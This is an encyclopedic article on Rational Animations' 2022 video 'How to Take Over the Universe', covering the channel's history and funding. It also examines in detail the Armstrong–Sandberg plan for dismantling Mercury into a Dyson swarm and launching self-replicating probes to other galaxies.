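# Rational Animations' "How to Take Over the Universe (in Three Easy Steps)"

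## The video, its source and its makers

Rational Animations' *How to take over the universe (in three easy steps)* (2022) is an animated YouTube video about how a civilization could spread from one solar system to billions of galaxies. It runs for more than fifteen minutes, and Pablo Stafforini's online bibliography gives its release date as 18 October 2022. Most of its engineering comes from "Eternity in six hours", a 2013 paper by Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg, then researchers at Oxford University. The Rational Animations channel makes animated explainers about reasoning, ethics and, increasingly, the risks of artificial intelligence.

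The video takes the form of a mock tutorial. In the script that Rational Animations posted with it, the narrator greets the viewer as a customer who wants to take over the universe and has come to the right place. The instructions follow:

1. Take the planet Mercury apart and build a Dyson swarm, which is a very large number of separate solar collectors orbiting a star and capturing much of its light.
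2. Build probes that can copy themselves.
3. Launch them at every reachable galaxy, meaning every galaxy that a probe launched now could still arrive at, given that space is expanding ever faster.

The viewer occasionally "interrupts" to protest that this sounds hard, and the narrator explains why it is easier than it looks. In the second step, the probe is the whole object that leaves the solar system. It consists of a replicator, which copies itself and builds other things from local material, and the fuel and rocket that slow the probe down on arrival.

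The plan in the video is to send probes to all the reachable galaxies at once, whereas science fiction usually has humanity fill the Milky Way star by star before moving to the nearest galaxy. A probe coasting through empty space burns no fuel, so a more distant galaxy mainly takes longer to reach. If humanity finished the Milky Way first, more galaxies would pass out of range in the meantime. On arrival a probe finds a planet, takes it apart, builds another Dyson swarm and sends new probes to every star in its galaxy, where they restart civilization. Humanity sends a slower wave of probes through the Milky Way only after the intergalactic wave has left. According to the narrator, Armstrong and Sandberg calculated that probes could reach 116 million galaxies at half the speed of light and 4 billion at 99% of it, with new civilizations starting up over the following 10 billion years. With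 a light enough replicator, the launches would use at most six hours of the Sun's output.

In the video, "easy" means that the plan needs little energy and material compared with what the solar system holds, little time on a cosmic scale, and technology that is not extremely far beyond today's. The method for deciding which technologies to allow is exploratory engineering, which means working out what known physics permits and future engineers could plausibly build, without designing it in detail. The choice depends mostly on two assumptions, that human technology can replicate any process in the natural world and that machines can take over any task. The narrator defends both by pointing to humanity's record so far, which gives them some support but is far from proof. The first is also too broad as worded, since nobody has a plausible way to make a neutron star, but the plan relies on a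 much narrower version of it, that machines could copy themselves as living things do. The script mentions AI only in discussing these assumptions, as a reason to expect automation to go further.

### The paper and the Fermi paradox

Armstrong and Sandberg worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research unit that applied mathematics, philosophy and science to large questions about humanity's prospects. Their paper appeared in the journal *Acta Astronautica*. Oxford University's announcement of the paper, *Silence in the sky*, starts with the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why nobody sees any sign of intelligent life elsewhere when it seems likely to arise there.

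Earlier work on the paradox was mostly about whether a civilization could spread through the Milky Way, so the silence had to be explained for only one galaxy. If travel between galaxies is also feasible, visitors could have set out from millions of other galaxies at almost any time in the past few billion years, and their absence also needs explaining. Sandberg said this makes the question billions of times harder.

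The usual explanations are then harder to defend. If intelligent life is rare, it has to be much rarer than one civilization per galaxy. If advanced civilizations prefer to stay at home, not one of them, across billions of galaxies and billions of years, can have done otherwise. Sandberg also doubted that all civilizations are at roughly the same stage of development, and Armstrong pointed out that most Earth-like planets are older than the Earth, many by billions of years. Civilizations may also tend to destroy themselves before they can spread, which worried Armstrong because it would mean that humanity is in more danger than people had thought.

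This argument requires only that expansion be feasible. Armstrong and Sandberg did not set out to settle whether humanity ought to expand, but they did discuss motives. Armstrong thought the best reason was probably pre-emption, meaning getting there before a group one would rather keep out. Sandberg's example was a race of slimy aliens who want to turn the universe into parking lots. Any civilization might have such motives, even one with no interest in owning galaxies, which makes it less believable that none of them expanded.

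The video does not misread the paper, though, since Armstrong himself said one could view it as a study of humanity's future, and the narrator does explain the Fermi point. The video changes the emphasis. The Fermi paradox is in the paper's subtitle, but the narrator brings it up near the end as "one additional point", then presents it as a reason to hurry, since aliens may be taking galaxies too. The script calls such aliens "grabby", economist Robin Hanson's term for civilizations that expand fast and visibly change the space they take. The channel had already made videos about his model. The video's closing call to go and take over the universe is not in the paper.

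### The channel

Emanuele Ascani and his partner, Michela Biancini, founded Rational Animations, according to Ascani's *Rational Animations is a 501(c)(3) nonprofit and is looking for board members*. They started the channel in February 2021. Ascani posts on forums as "Writer" because he writes the scripts. In *Introducing Rational Animations*, from May 2021, he described the mission as making high-quality animated videos about rationality and effective altruism for a broader audience (Writer, 2021).

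Rationalism and effective altruism are communities as well as sets of ideas. The rationalists gathered around LessWrong, a forum where people discuss how to reason and decide better, and where AI has long been a preoccupation. Effective altruism is an overlapping movement whose members use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good. Two ideas common in both groups form the background to a video like this one. Longtermism is the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time. Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's potential. Both ideas are connected to a plan for settling billions of galaxies, since a larger possible future means more to lose. Neither term occurs in the script, but the channel makes that argument in other videos.

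Writer was wary of these ties from the start and promised never to advertise LessWrong or the Effective Altruism Forum aggressively, because he feared that a rush of newcomers would spoil them. In April 2021 the Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund gave the channel a grant that covered equipment, six months of the animator's salary and a new narrator.

Some forum readers disliked the first videos. One video, on the halo effect (the tendency to let one good or bad trait affect one's judgement of everything else about a person), was titled "Why Your Life Is Harder When You Are Ugly". A commenter said that titles like this gave no hint of a connection with rationality, and that another video, which argued that truth-seekers must accept looking "cringe", lacked a solid argument. The same commenter warned that broad outreach is hard to reverse once a bad message is out. Writer changed the titles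 of the first two animated videos. In later comments on the channel's introduction to longtermism, one reader called the earlier videos clickbait and could not tell whether their content was legitimate science. Writer then made new thumbnails and removed effective altruism from the channel's description, reasoning that he could improve with less worry if his mistakes were less likely to embarrass the movement.

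By the autumn of 2022 the production had improved greatly, and Rational Animations called *How to Take Over the Universe* its highest-quality video so far. In *electroswing's Shortform*, the forum user electroswing still wanted a more consistent brand. Electroswing had found the cartoon dogs and cats in an earlier video off-putting, but thought they worked in this one because they were subtle and the animation felt cohesive. The channel's regular narrator was by then Robert Miles, whom Shapira introduces in *Rob Miles, Top AI Safety Communicator* as the most popular AI safety teacher on YouTube. In forum comments from around that time, Writer said that he was spending far less on scripts than on animation, and that he hoped to bring in at least one fact-checker later. The numbers the narrator gives therefore get their authority mostly from the paper.

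### Money, audience and the turn to AI

The largest known funder is Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker with close links to effective altruism. It first gave support in November 2021, with two grants totalling $285,000, its only funding that preceded the video. The grants went towards animation costs for videos about AI and AI risk, rationality, effective altruism and transformative technology, with the stated aim of helping to grow the community of people who want to reduce global catastrophic risks. Open Philanthropy added $1 million in May 2023. The third round, in February 2024, was a single grant that it announced as €2.74 million (almost $3 million) over two years. *Rational Animations* (2024), a later listing by its partner Good Ventures, gives half that amount for the same grant, €1.37 million (about $1.5 million), and notes that the amount changed in January 2025 but doesn't explain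 why. On the lower figure, the three rounds total about $2.8 million.

AI was among the funded subjects a year before the video came out, but the channel focused on it more afterwards. Writer's later videos included an introduction to mechanistic interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a neural network), a video on goal misgeneralization (when a system learns a different goal from the one its trainers intended) and a collaboration with the campaign group ControlAI. By April 2025 the channel mentioned a remote team of about 40 people with a particular focus on AI safety and alignment in its own description, which vidIQ's *Rational Animations YouTube Channel Stats* (2025) reproduces. The company is now a nonprofit. The 2022 video is not about AI, though someone who discovers it through this later work may well think it is.

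On 17 August 2026 the channel had 470,000 subscribers and 34.2 million total views, according to OutlierKit's *Rational Animations YouTube channel analysis*. The total slightly overstates the views of the animated work, because about 5.5 million are of a clip Ascani uploaded to the same account years before Rational Animations existed, showing Conway's Game of Life, a simple mathematical simulation. For comparison, a single video on AI in Context, a newer channel run by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, has passed 10 million views.

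Abramovitch and Chen (2025), in *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"*, tried to work out what it costs AI safety channels to reach their audiences. They estimated the minutes people spent watching each channel, using the creators' own data where available and otherwise assuming that viewers watch a third of a video. They then multiplied the minutes by three scores: the quality of the audience, how well the message comes across, and how closely that message matches the one the assessor wants to spread. Finally, they divided by cost to get "quality-adjusted viewer-minutes" per dollar.

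Rational Animations had the most views of any channel in the comparison but came eighth on this measure. Michael Trazzi, who runs one of the competing channels, objected to several of the scores, which are plainly subjective. He thought it excessive, for instance, to rate the audience of Miles's own channel three times as highly as that of Rational Animations. Abramovitch replied that the channel also comes eighth without the scores. It ranks low because of its high costs. Rational Animations told the researchers that its grants added up to $4,395,132, which by Abramovitch's account is more than all the other channels spent put together. The total includes $400,000 from the FTX Future Fund, a charitable fund that opened and collapsed within 2022, so some of that money may have helped to pay for *How to Take Over the Universe*. When another commenter recalculated the table by views instead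 of minutes, Rational Animations got about five views per dollar and AI in Context about 36.

How much this matters depends on what the videos are for. One commenter compared counting viewer-minutes to counting the bednets a malaria charity hands out instead of the malaria cases it prevents. Watch time doesn't measure whether viewers changed their minds or careers. The figures are also averages over everything the channel had made by 2025, and a scale for rating AI safety messages is of little use for a video that mentions AI once.

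## Step one: taking Mercury apart to build a Dyson swarm

Launching probes at billions of galaxies takes far more energy than humanity has today, so the plan starts by collecting it. Because nobody has built the machinery this would need, *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) relies on exploratory engineering, which it illustrates with a diagram from Eric Drexler, a pioneer of nanotechnology. In this method, showing that people could plausibly build a design is much harder than checking that it breaks no physical law. For example, physics seems to allow molecular machines with all sorts of uses, but we can't infer from that whether, when or how they will arrive.

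The plan tries to deal with the hard part by assuming that people can copy anything in nature and that machines can take over any task. The first assumption fails for neutron stars and black holes, but the plan doesn't need to copy either. It uses nature to show that certain things are possible. An acorn, for example, shows that a small object can build a large structure and produce more acorns. This is good evidence that physics allows such a machine, but weaker evidence that people could engineer one, because an acorn has soil, water and air to work with. The probes depend heavily on this argument, but the swarm depends on it much less, since a mirror doesn't imitate anything alive.

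The swarm depends on the automation assumption because mining, smelting, manufacturing and repairs on Mercury would have to continue for decades, on a scale no human workforce could manage. Armstrong and Sandberg include building new machines and factories among the tasks to automate, so the size of the job matters little given enough time and energy. As evidence, they cite humanity's record, the prospect of better AI, and a 1980 NASA design for a self-copying lunar factory, which nobody built.

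Building the swarm would require machines that could handle mining, metalworking, electronics and their own upkeep, but not "any task", such as practicing medicine or law. Armstrong and Sandberg expect self-copying machines and AI to become available sometime in the next few millennia, so their timetable for Mercury starts only once the technology exists.

### The swarm and the feedback loop

The separate orbiting collectors of a Dyson swarm need little strength and can be made from ordinary materials, whereas a rigid shell around the Sun would have to withstand enormous forces. In the lightest design that Armstrong and Sandberg consider, large thin mirrors focus sunlight on a heat engine, perhaps with solar cells as well. Mercury is a convenient source of material because it is close to the Sun and about 70% metal.

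A sphere with the radius of Mercury's orbit has an area of 4.21 × 10²² square metres. Half of Mercury's mass, spread evenly over it, comes to 3.92 kg per square metre, enough for a sheet of iron half a millimetre thick, and real mirrors could be much thinner.

The energy to take the planet apart comes from the swarm itself. Machines mine rock and launch it, factories turn it into collectors, and the collectors send back power for more mining. Armstrong and Sandberg start with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury. They assume that a third of the sunlight reaching a collector ends up as usable power on Mercury, that a tenth of this power goes into lifting material, and that the lifting takes 9 megajoules per kilogram. Half of the material is suitable for collectors, and each load takes five years to process and put into orbit. The first cycle then goes like this:

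1. The panels receive about 9 gigawatts of sunlight and deliver 3 gigawatts of power.
2. A tenth of that, 300 megawatts, lifts about 33 kg of rock per second.
3. In five years the machines lift 5.3 million tonnes, of which 2.6 million tonnes are usable.
4. At 3.92 kg per square metre, this makes about 670 square kilometres of collectors.

If every five-year cycle multiplies the area by 670, six cycles are enough to cover the whole sphere. That takes 30 years, close to the 31 years and 85 days that Armstrong and Sandberg calculate. This is only a rough check, because collectors would arrive in a steady stream and lifting gets easier as the planet shrinks. Most of the mass leaves in the last four years, as expected from exponential growth.

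According to both the paper and the video, the details hardly matter as long as the loop works, and this is largely true of the efficiencies. The same batch calculation gives about 46 years if 1% of the power goes into lifting instead of 10%, and about 53 years if the processing time doubles to ten years. Even if each five-year cycle only doubled the number of collectors, the job would take under 280 years.

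Some of the assumptions are still generous. In this calculation, a collector takes less than three days to produce as much energy as was used to make it, whereas power sources on Earth today take roughly a year. Part of the gap is reasonable, because sunlight near Mercury is nearly seven times as strong as near the Earth and a collector in orbit has no nights. If collectors took longer, growth would slow but not stop. A fixed limit on how much power the machines on Mercury can use is a more serious problem, because once they reach it, extra collectors no longer speed up the mining.

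### Heat and the rate of mining

If nine-tenths of Mercury were removed in the final four years, machines would have to dig up about 110 tonnes an hour from every square metre of its original surface. They would be removing a layer about 20 metres deep each hour from the ground they stood on.

Heat is another problem. Lifting the whole planet against its own gravity takes 1.8 × 10³⁰ joules, or an average of 1.4 × 10²² watts over four years. A planet in a vacuum can lose heat only by radiating it, at a rate that rises with the fourth power of its temperature. If just 1% of the lifting power turned into heat at the surface, the ground would have to reach about 2,400 kelvin (some 2,100 °C) to radiate it away, well above iron's melting point of about 1,800 K.

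That figure is optimistic. Only a tenth of the power goes into lifting, and the rest is wasted or goes into breaking chemical bonds and processing material. If all that remaining power became heat on Mercury, the surface would settle at around 13,000 K, more than twice the temperature of the Sun's surface. Armstrong and Sandberg worry about how to cool Mercury's core, and the narrator repeats the point, but neither the paper nor the video deals with the heat from the work itself.

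An undated blog post, *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature*, assumes that the machines produce as much waste heat as the energy they use to lift material. On that assumption, the operation reaches its heat limit after about two decades and then needs decades to millennia longer than the paper allows. The table shows how strongly the result depends on the temperature the equipment can withstand and the amount of waste heat. It uses Mercury's original surface area and leaves out the early growth phase.

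| Surface temperature | What happens there | Time to lift Mercury if heat equals lifting energy | Time if heat is 1% of lifting energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 K | Iron and rock stay solid | 13,000 years | 130 years |
| 2,000 K | Most of Mercury's material melts | 840 years | 8 years |
| 3,000 K | Most of it boils | 170 years | Under 2 years |
| 4,000 K | Even the most heat-resistant materials melt | 50 years | 6 months |

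Keeping the waste to 1% would be extraordinary for equipment that has to receive beamed power, convert it and launch rock into space. The receivers may be the weakest point, because they would have to stay solid and efficient at temperatures that ruin solar panels.

A commenter below the script that Rational Animations posted on the Effective Altruism Forum also noticed the heat problem, but got the numbers wrong. The commenter put the square of the ratio between the Sun's radius and Mercury's at 200 billion, but it is about 81,000. Mercury would therefore have to absorb about 5 × 10²¹ watts, rather than the commenter's 2 × 10¹⁸, before each square metre of its surface received as much power as a square metre of the Sun gives off.

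The same commenter cited the constant radiance theorem, under which no arrangement of mirrors and lenses can make light more intense than it was at its source. This would rule out powering the final years with focused sunlight alone. But in the paper, the collectors first convert a third of the energy into useful work and shed the rest as heat in space. The theorem doesn't limit how tightly one can concentrate work, so a solar-powered laser can heat a small target well beyond the temperature of the Sun's surface. The theorem therefore doesn't prevent the collectors from getting the power to Mercury, but the commenter was right that keeping the machinery there solid is a problem.

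### Ways around the heat

Moving the processing into orbit would help a lot, because Mercury would then have to shed only the heat from mining and launching. Armstrong and Sandberg already put the factory there in their sketch of a small mining operation that a major government could attempt today. *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature* goes further with a "sky scoop", a heavy metal satellite that catches rock in passing after machines throw it a few hundred metres up. The satellite also carries off the heat of the impact. How large the scoop would have to be to survive is an open question.

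Radiators would need about 34 times Mercury's surface area to bring the 2,400 K case down to 1,000 K, and something would have to hold them up against the planet's gravity. In the 13,000 K case, they would need about 30,000 times Mercury's surface area. Pumping the heat into the planet instead would be difficult because rock conducts heat badly. Heat spreads only about 25 metres down through it in a decade.

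The simplest solution to the heat problem is to take Mercury apart more slowly. Even 13,000 years is very little next to the billions of years the probes spend travelling, so the problem casts more doubt on the 31-year figure than on the plan as a whole.

Taking Mercury apart may also be unnecessary. Armstrong and Sandberg think the likeliest mirror is a film about a thousandth of a millimetre thick, on a frame of stiffer struts. In iron, such a film weighs about 8 grams per square metre, and enough of it to surround the Sun would use 0.1% of Mercury's mass. If half the mined rock were still waste, and the machines still produced as much heat as lifting energy, lifting the material with the surface at 1,000 K would take about 45 years instead of 13,000. The struts and heat engines would add to that. If they weighed ten times as much as the film, lifting everything would take about 500 years.

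Sunlight pushes on a collector, which limits how thin it can be. *Micron-Scale Technosignatures* (2026) puts the minimum at about 0.8 grams per square metre, below which the push exceeds the Sun's gravity. At that minimum, a full swarm at the Earth's distance from the Sun would weigh about 2 × 10²⁰ kg, less than a tenth of the mass of the asteroid belt. The narrator allows that a large asteroid might be enough if better materials came along, but calls taking Mercury apart the conservative assumption. That assumption is conservative about materials but much less so about heat, because heavy collectors require lifting far more rock.

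The plan also doesn't need all of the Sun's light. *Retaining Earth's Habitability Beyond the Life of the Sun* (2026), a study of ways to slow the Sun's ageing, estimates that capturing 1% of the Sun's output would take about 0.7% of Mercury's mass, even with foil half a millimetre thick, and that such a swarm could be ready within decades. It would take 25 days to power the launches that a complete swarm could power in six hours. I think a smaller swarm is the best reply to the heat objection, since it needs no new materials and leaves Mercury almost intact.

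### Keeping the collectors apart

The collectors in a swarm also have to avoid hitting each other. Armstrong and Sandberg regard collisions as a minor difficulty, since usable orbit designs exist and the collectors would have plenty of energy for small corrections. Viewers of the video disagreed about whether coordination would become unmanageable as the numbers grew. The difficulty need not grow exponentially, though one viewer feared it would. Even if every collector tracked every other, the number of pairs would rise only with the square of the number of collectors. Most would need to track only their neighbours, as birds in a flock do. But birds in flocks do sometimes crash, and in a dense swarm one collision can cause many more.

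Lacki (2025), in *Ground to Dust*, calculated that in a full, unsteered swarm on random orbits at the Earth's distance from a Sun-like star, a collector would have its first collision after about two months on average. Each crash throws out fragments that cause further crashes, and this chain reaction has a characteristic time of about two days. *Dust to Dust* (2026) likewise concludes that an unguided full swarm on random orbits would destroy itself immediately.

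Random orbits would be a bad choice, but orderly ones have problems too. Circular orbits of the same size around the same star always cross, just as any two great circles on a globe do. Lacki proposes giving each ring of collectors its own distance from the Sun and tilting it only slightly relative to the next, which leaves most of the available space empty. If the builders add more rings than this arrangement allows, collectors in one ring have to pass through the gaps in another, and every collector needs propulsion and navigation. Even well-separated rings need upkeep, because the planets' gravity can make their orbits cross within some millions of years.

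Thin collectors are both harder and easier to steer because sunlight pushes them more strongly relative to the Sun's gravity. By Lacki's formula, that push is about 0.02% of the Sun's pull for half a millimetre of iron, but about 10% for a film a thousandth of a millimetre thick. With film that thin, small differences in tilt or wear can send neighbouring collectors onto different paths. But *Stellar engines and Dyson bubbles can be stable* (2026) identifies arrangements of reflecting discs that stay stable without active control. Builders could also use light pressure to stack orbits in parallel planes, which would in principle reduce collisions.

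Armstrong and Sandberg are therefore too relaxed about traffic control, but they need much less of it than a builder who wants a swarm to last. Lacki is mainly interested in whether swarms could outlive their makers and remain visible to astronomers. *Retaining Earth's Habitability Beyond the Life of the Sun* raises doubts about maintenance because its swarm has to keep working for very long periods. A swarm for launching probes only has to survive its construction and the launches, which is still demanding but doesn't take millions of years.

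### How fast automated industry could grow

The feedback loop covers energy and material but not the machines, which have to multiply as fast as the collectors. Going from one square kilometre of collectors to a full swarm takes about 55 doublings, so finishing in 31 years requires a doubling roughly every seven months.

Factories have occasionally grown this fast. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a report for the research group Epoch AI, collects examples of sudden demand. American production of fighter planes grew 2.8-fold a year during the Second World War, doubling about every eight months. But this growth lasted only a few years, amounted to far fewer than 55 doublings, and took place in a country that could convert its car factories.

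Robot production today mostly grows more slowly than the Mercury schedule requires. Denain and Rivière estimate that the number of humanoid robots made each year is doubling every six months, but from a base of only about 16,000 in 2025, and many buyers want them for research or marketing. Output of robotic arms, an established industry, doubles about every eight years. Building a new factory takes six to nine months at best in China, so building one could take a whole doubling period on the Mercury schedule. However, their forecasts mostly leave out robots that build robots, which the Mercury plan depends on.

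In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), estimates how fast growth could be once machines do all the work. He used US government tables for 2017 showing what each of 402 industries buys from the others, along with data on the equipment each one holds. He then calculated how fast the whole system could expand if it reinvested its output and could build its own workers. It would double about once a year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction delays. If half of the output went to other uses, it would double every 20 months.

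At one doubling a year, the swarm would take 55 years, and at one doubling every 20 months, about 92. Both are longer than 31 years, but not dramatically longer. The comparison is loose because Binder's figures describe industry on Earth, which has air, water and existing suppliers. A Mercury operation would have stronger sunlight and fewer products to make, but it would have to make nearly all of them itself, including the computer chips.

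In the January 2026 podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill consider a case for much faster growth, with industry doubling every week, and the limits that natural resources might set. They describe a progression from AI directing human workers, to machines that copy themselves, to factories that build with atomic precision. If industry doubled weekly, the 55 doublings would take about a year, and Mercury's heat limit would constrain the work long before any shortage of machines did.

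Tasks that resist automation could be a bigger obstacle than slow doubling. Binder argues that they would barely limit growth on Earth at first, because if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers, which would leave time to automate the rest. But the swarm has to grow about 40 million billion-fold. Almost any job that still needed people, or any part that still had to come from Earth, would stop the loop long before the swarm was finished.

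## Steps two and three: building and launching the probes

The swarm supplies the energy for the launches, and heavier probes need more of it. Almost all of a probe's mass is fuel for slowing down at the destination. Each extra gram of replicator can require as much as a tonne of fuel, so the plan starts with the smallest replicator that seems plausible.

### The replicator

Armstrong and Sandberg first set lower and upper limits on the mass of a self-replicating machine. The lower limit, about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ kg, is the mass of a molecular assembler, a machine that builds things atom by atom. Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle designed one on paper, but nobody knows how to make it. The upper limit, 500 tonnes, comes from a fusion-powered design in Freitas's *A Self-Reproducing Interstellar Probe* (1980). That design needed technology only about ten times better than what existed in 1980, and it would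 take 500 years to copy itself.

The narrator attributes the 500-tonne figure to NASA's self-copying lunar factory. That factory was a separate design that Freitas built on, and its starting package weighed 100 tonnes, according to Freitas and Merkle's 2004 book *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*. The mistake doesn't affect any of the calculations.

Between these limits, Armstrong and Sandberg settle on a 30-gram probe modelled on an acorn. The smallest acorns weigh about a gram, and the rest allows for harsher surroundings, an AI and manipulator arms. They imagine a centipede-like body to move the first solar collectors into place and root-like parts to draw materials out of rock. The instructions would add only a few grams, since DNA can store about 9 × 10²⁰ bits per gram.

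Unlike an acorn, the replicator must eventually produce electronics, refineries and a launcher. But the plan can tolerate a much heavier machine, because the launch energy rises only in proportion to the replicator's mass. With a one-tonne replicator, the energy needed would rise from six hours of the swarm's output to about 23 years of it.

### Why stopping sets the launch mass

A rocket changes speed by throwing material out of one end, and the faster this exhaust, the less material it needs. At speeds close to that of light, the relation is:

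Δv = c × tanh[(u/c) × ln(m₀/m₁)]

Here Δv is the change in speed, c is the speed of light, u is the exhaust speed, m₀ is the mass before the burn and m₁ the mass after it. The tanh function keeps the result below light speed however much fuel the rocket burns. Turned round, the equation gives the mass needed at launch:

m₀/m₁ = exp[artanh(Δv/c) ÷ (u/c)]

Armstrong and Sandberg's fusion rocket has an exhaust speed of 8.43% of light speed. To stop from 80% of light speed, it needs a mass ratio of about 450,000, so a 30-gram replicator needs a probe of 13.6 tonnes, which they round up to 15. A fission rocket has a slower exhaust, at 3.97% of light speed, and needs a 31-tonne probe to stop the same replicator from 50% of light speed, which they round up to 35. A fission probe able to stop from 99% would be heavier than Jupiter. An antimatter rocket has an exhaust speed of 56.7% of light speed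 and can stop from 99% with a 3.2 kg probe, which they round up to 5 kg.

These masses are based on the assumption that the rocket is 95% fuel and gradually feeds its own engine into the exhaust until only the replicator is left.

### The launcher

If the probes also used rockets to leave the solar system, the mass ratio would be squared, and the 15-tonne fusion probe would weigh millions of tonnes. Armstrong and Sandberg therefore use launchers that stay behind. In a coilgun, the probe flies along a line of electromagnetic coils that switch on and off in sequence to pull it forward. With superconducting coils, the theoretical efficiency is close to 100%, but Armstrong and Sandberg assume 50%.

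When Muehlhauser (2014) asked about these launchers in *Anders Sandberg on Space Colonization*, Sandberg called them a modest extrapolation of current engineering. "Modest" seems generous, because even accelerating at 100,000 times Earth's gravity, a probe would need about 60 million km to reach 80% of light speed, slightly more than Mercury's distance from the Sun. The coils could float separately in space, but they would have to stay aligned over that distance.

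Lasers need no barrel, but their beams spread out. Bailer-Jones (2026), in *The Physics of Interstellar Travel*, estimates that bringing even a gram-scale sail to 8.5% of light speed takes roughly a 100-gigawatt laser and a telescope array about a kilometre across. A swarm has far more power than that, so the difficulty for a heavy probe is keeping the beam on it long enough. Sandberg suggested guiding the light with long lines of very thin, free-floating lenses, an idea he and Armstrong had not yet fully worked out.

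### Dust and the number of probes

Armstrong and Sandberg give the probes no shield and launch spares instead. The number of probes needed for one to arrive, on average, is:

R = exp(dAρ)

The expected number of dangerous hits is the product of the distance d, the area A of the probe's front, and the number ρ of dangerous dust grains per unit volume. The chance of no dangerous hits falls exponentially as the expected number rises.

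A hit counts as dangerous if it releases more energy than a grenade, about 800 kilojoules. At 99% of light speed, a grain about a hundredth of a millimetre across is enough. At that speed, a probe with a front of one square centimetre would take about 3.4 such hits on the longest journeys, which gives R = 30.7. Armstrong and Sandberg round this up to 40 probes per galaxy. At 50% and 80% of light speed, R is below two, so they send two per galaxy.

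"Eternity in Six Hours" names dust as one of the two weakest parts of the design. If there were ten times as many large grains, probes travelling at 99% of light speed would need to be sent in groups of about 10¹⁵ per galaxy instead of 40. The paper concludes that it would then be hard to reach anything outside the Local Group, the small cluster of galaxies that contains the Milky Way.

That conclusion is too pessimistic, even on their own figures. Sandberg told Muehlhauser that a single probe could expect to travel 1,194 megaparsecs, or 3.9 billion light-years. With ten times as much dust, the expected distance would still be 390 million light-years, far more than the Local Group's width of about 10 million light-years.

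The formula also uses today's dust density for the whole trip, although the expansion of the universe thins the dust over time. Accounting for this with the paper's own cosmological figures cuts the expected hits on the longest journeys by about 60%. Three or four probes per galaxy would then be enough, instead of 40. Ten times as much dust would require a few hundred thousand probes per galaxy, which would take a couple of years of the swarm's output, unless galaxies add a lot of new dust in the meantime.

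The one-square-centimetre front is harder to justify for the heavy probes, because 35 tonnes of uranium in a rod that thin would be 18 km long. With a front of 100 square centimetres, the rod would be under 200 metres long, and about ten unshielded probes per galaxy would be enough.

Later research has looked at smaller grains and gas, which Armstrong and Sandberg ignore. Hoang, Lazarian and colleagues (2016), in *The interaction of relativistic spacecrafts with the interstellar medium*, modelled a gram-scale craft flying to Alpha Centauri at 20% of light speed. Fine dust would strip about half a millimetre from its front. A single grain 15 thousandths of a millimetre in radius could destroy it, but such grains are extremely rare in standard models. Scaling the erosion to an intergalactic journey at 50% of light speed, with the paper's dust density, gives a loss of roughly a centimetre, and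 a probe weighing tonnes could easily carry a shield that thick.

This is still only theory. *Radiation conditions in relativistic interstellar flight* (2020) notes that nobody can accelerate dust grains to such speeds in a laboratory. To protect against steady erosion, *Pros and Cons of relativistic interstellar flight* (2018) suggests a front layer of ice that the craft keeps regrowing.

Gas hits a fast probe as a beam of radiation. Lubin, Cohen and Erlikhman (2022), in *Radiation Effects from ISM and Cosmic Ray Particle Impacts on Relativistic Spacecraft*, show that nearly all of this radiation comes from straight ahead, which makes it easier to block. But on the longest journeys a probe would pass through about a thousand times as much gas as on the way to Alpha Centauri. At 99% of light speed the particles also penetrate much deeper, so the fastest probes would need heavy protection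 or constant repair.

### Getting out of the Milky Way

Dust can be a few million times denser inside a galaxy than outside. Sandberg estimated that an unshielded probe could be expected to travel only about a thousand parsecs (3,300 light-years) there. Armstrong and Sandberg therefore warn that launching directly from the Sun may not be feasible, and suggest a few staging points several thousand parsecs outside the galaxy. A probe travelling at half the speed of light would take tens of thousands of years to reach them.

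The narrator leaves this out, though it affects the plan's order, which puts the Milky Way last. To use staging points, humanity would first have to send slower or better-shielded probes to the galaxy's outskirts to build new power supplies and launchers there. Sandberg thought shields good enough for travel within the galaxy were possible if engineers could build with atomic precision, but he based this on an informal, unpublished analysis.

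### Where the six hours come from

The six hours belong to the fusion probes, launched at 80% of light speed:

1. About 762 million galaxies are within reach. Armstrong and Sandberg get this number by multiplying the volume of reachable space by the average density of bright galaxies.
2. Two probes for each galaxy make 1.52 billion probes.
3. Each 15-tonne probe needs 9 × 10²⁰ joules of kinetic energy, or 1.37 × 10³⁰ joules for all of them.
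4. At 50% efficiency, the launcher uses 2.74 × 10³⁰ joules.
5. The Sun gives off 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, and the swarm turns a third of it into useful power.
6. Dividing the energy by the power gives about 21,600 seconds, or six hours.

This measures energy and isn't a realistic schedule. Launching everything in six hours would mean sending off about 70,000 probes a second.

| Rocket | Launch speed (% of light speed) | Probe mass | Galaxies reached | Probes per galaxy | Swarm output needed, 30 g replicator | Swarm output needed, 500-tonne replicator |
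|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 50% | 35 tonnes | 116 million | 2 | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| Fusion | 80% | 15 tonnes | 762 million | 2 | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| Antimatter | 99% | 5 kg | 4.13 billion | 40 | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |
| None | 99% | 1 kg | 4.13 billion | 40 | 24 minutes | 754 years |

The masses in the table are for the 30-gram replicator. The probes without rockets rely on the expansion of the universe to slow them down, which works only for very distant galaxies.

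The narrator opens the video by promising "as many as four billion galaxies" for six hours of the Sun's energy, which combines two different cases. The six-hour launch reaches 762 million galaxies, while reaching four billion requires probes travelling at 99% of light speed. Those probes need less than six hours of the Sun's energy, but much more speculative technology. The 2.3-hour figure for antimatter covers both the launch and the fuel, but it holds only if making the antimatter wastes little energy. If making it were 1% efficient, the total would be about 18 hours, which is still very little.

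The narrator also says that 500-tonne replicators would take "hundreds of years" of the Sun's energy. That is true of two of the four cases, but the fusion case takes 11,400 years. The fission case would use about 10²⁰ kg of uranium, which is about a thousand times what all four rocky planets contain at the concentration Armstrong and Sandberg assume for Mercury. They suggest aiming at clusters or superclusters and spreading out from there, which could cut the energy and fuel a hundredfold or a thousandfold.

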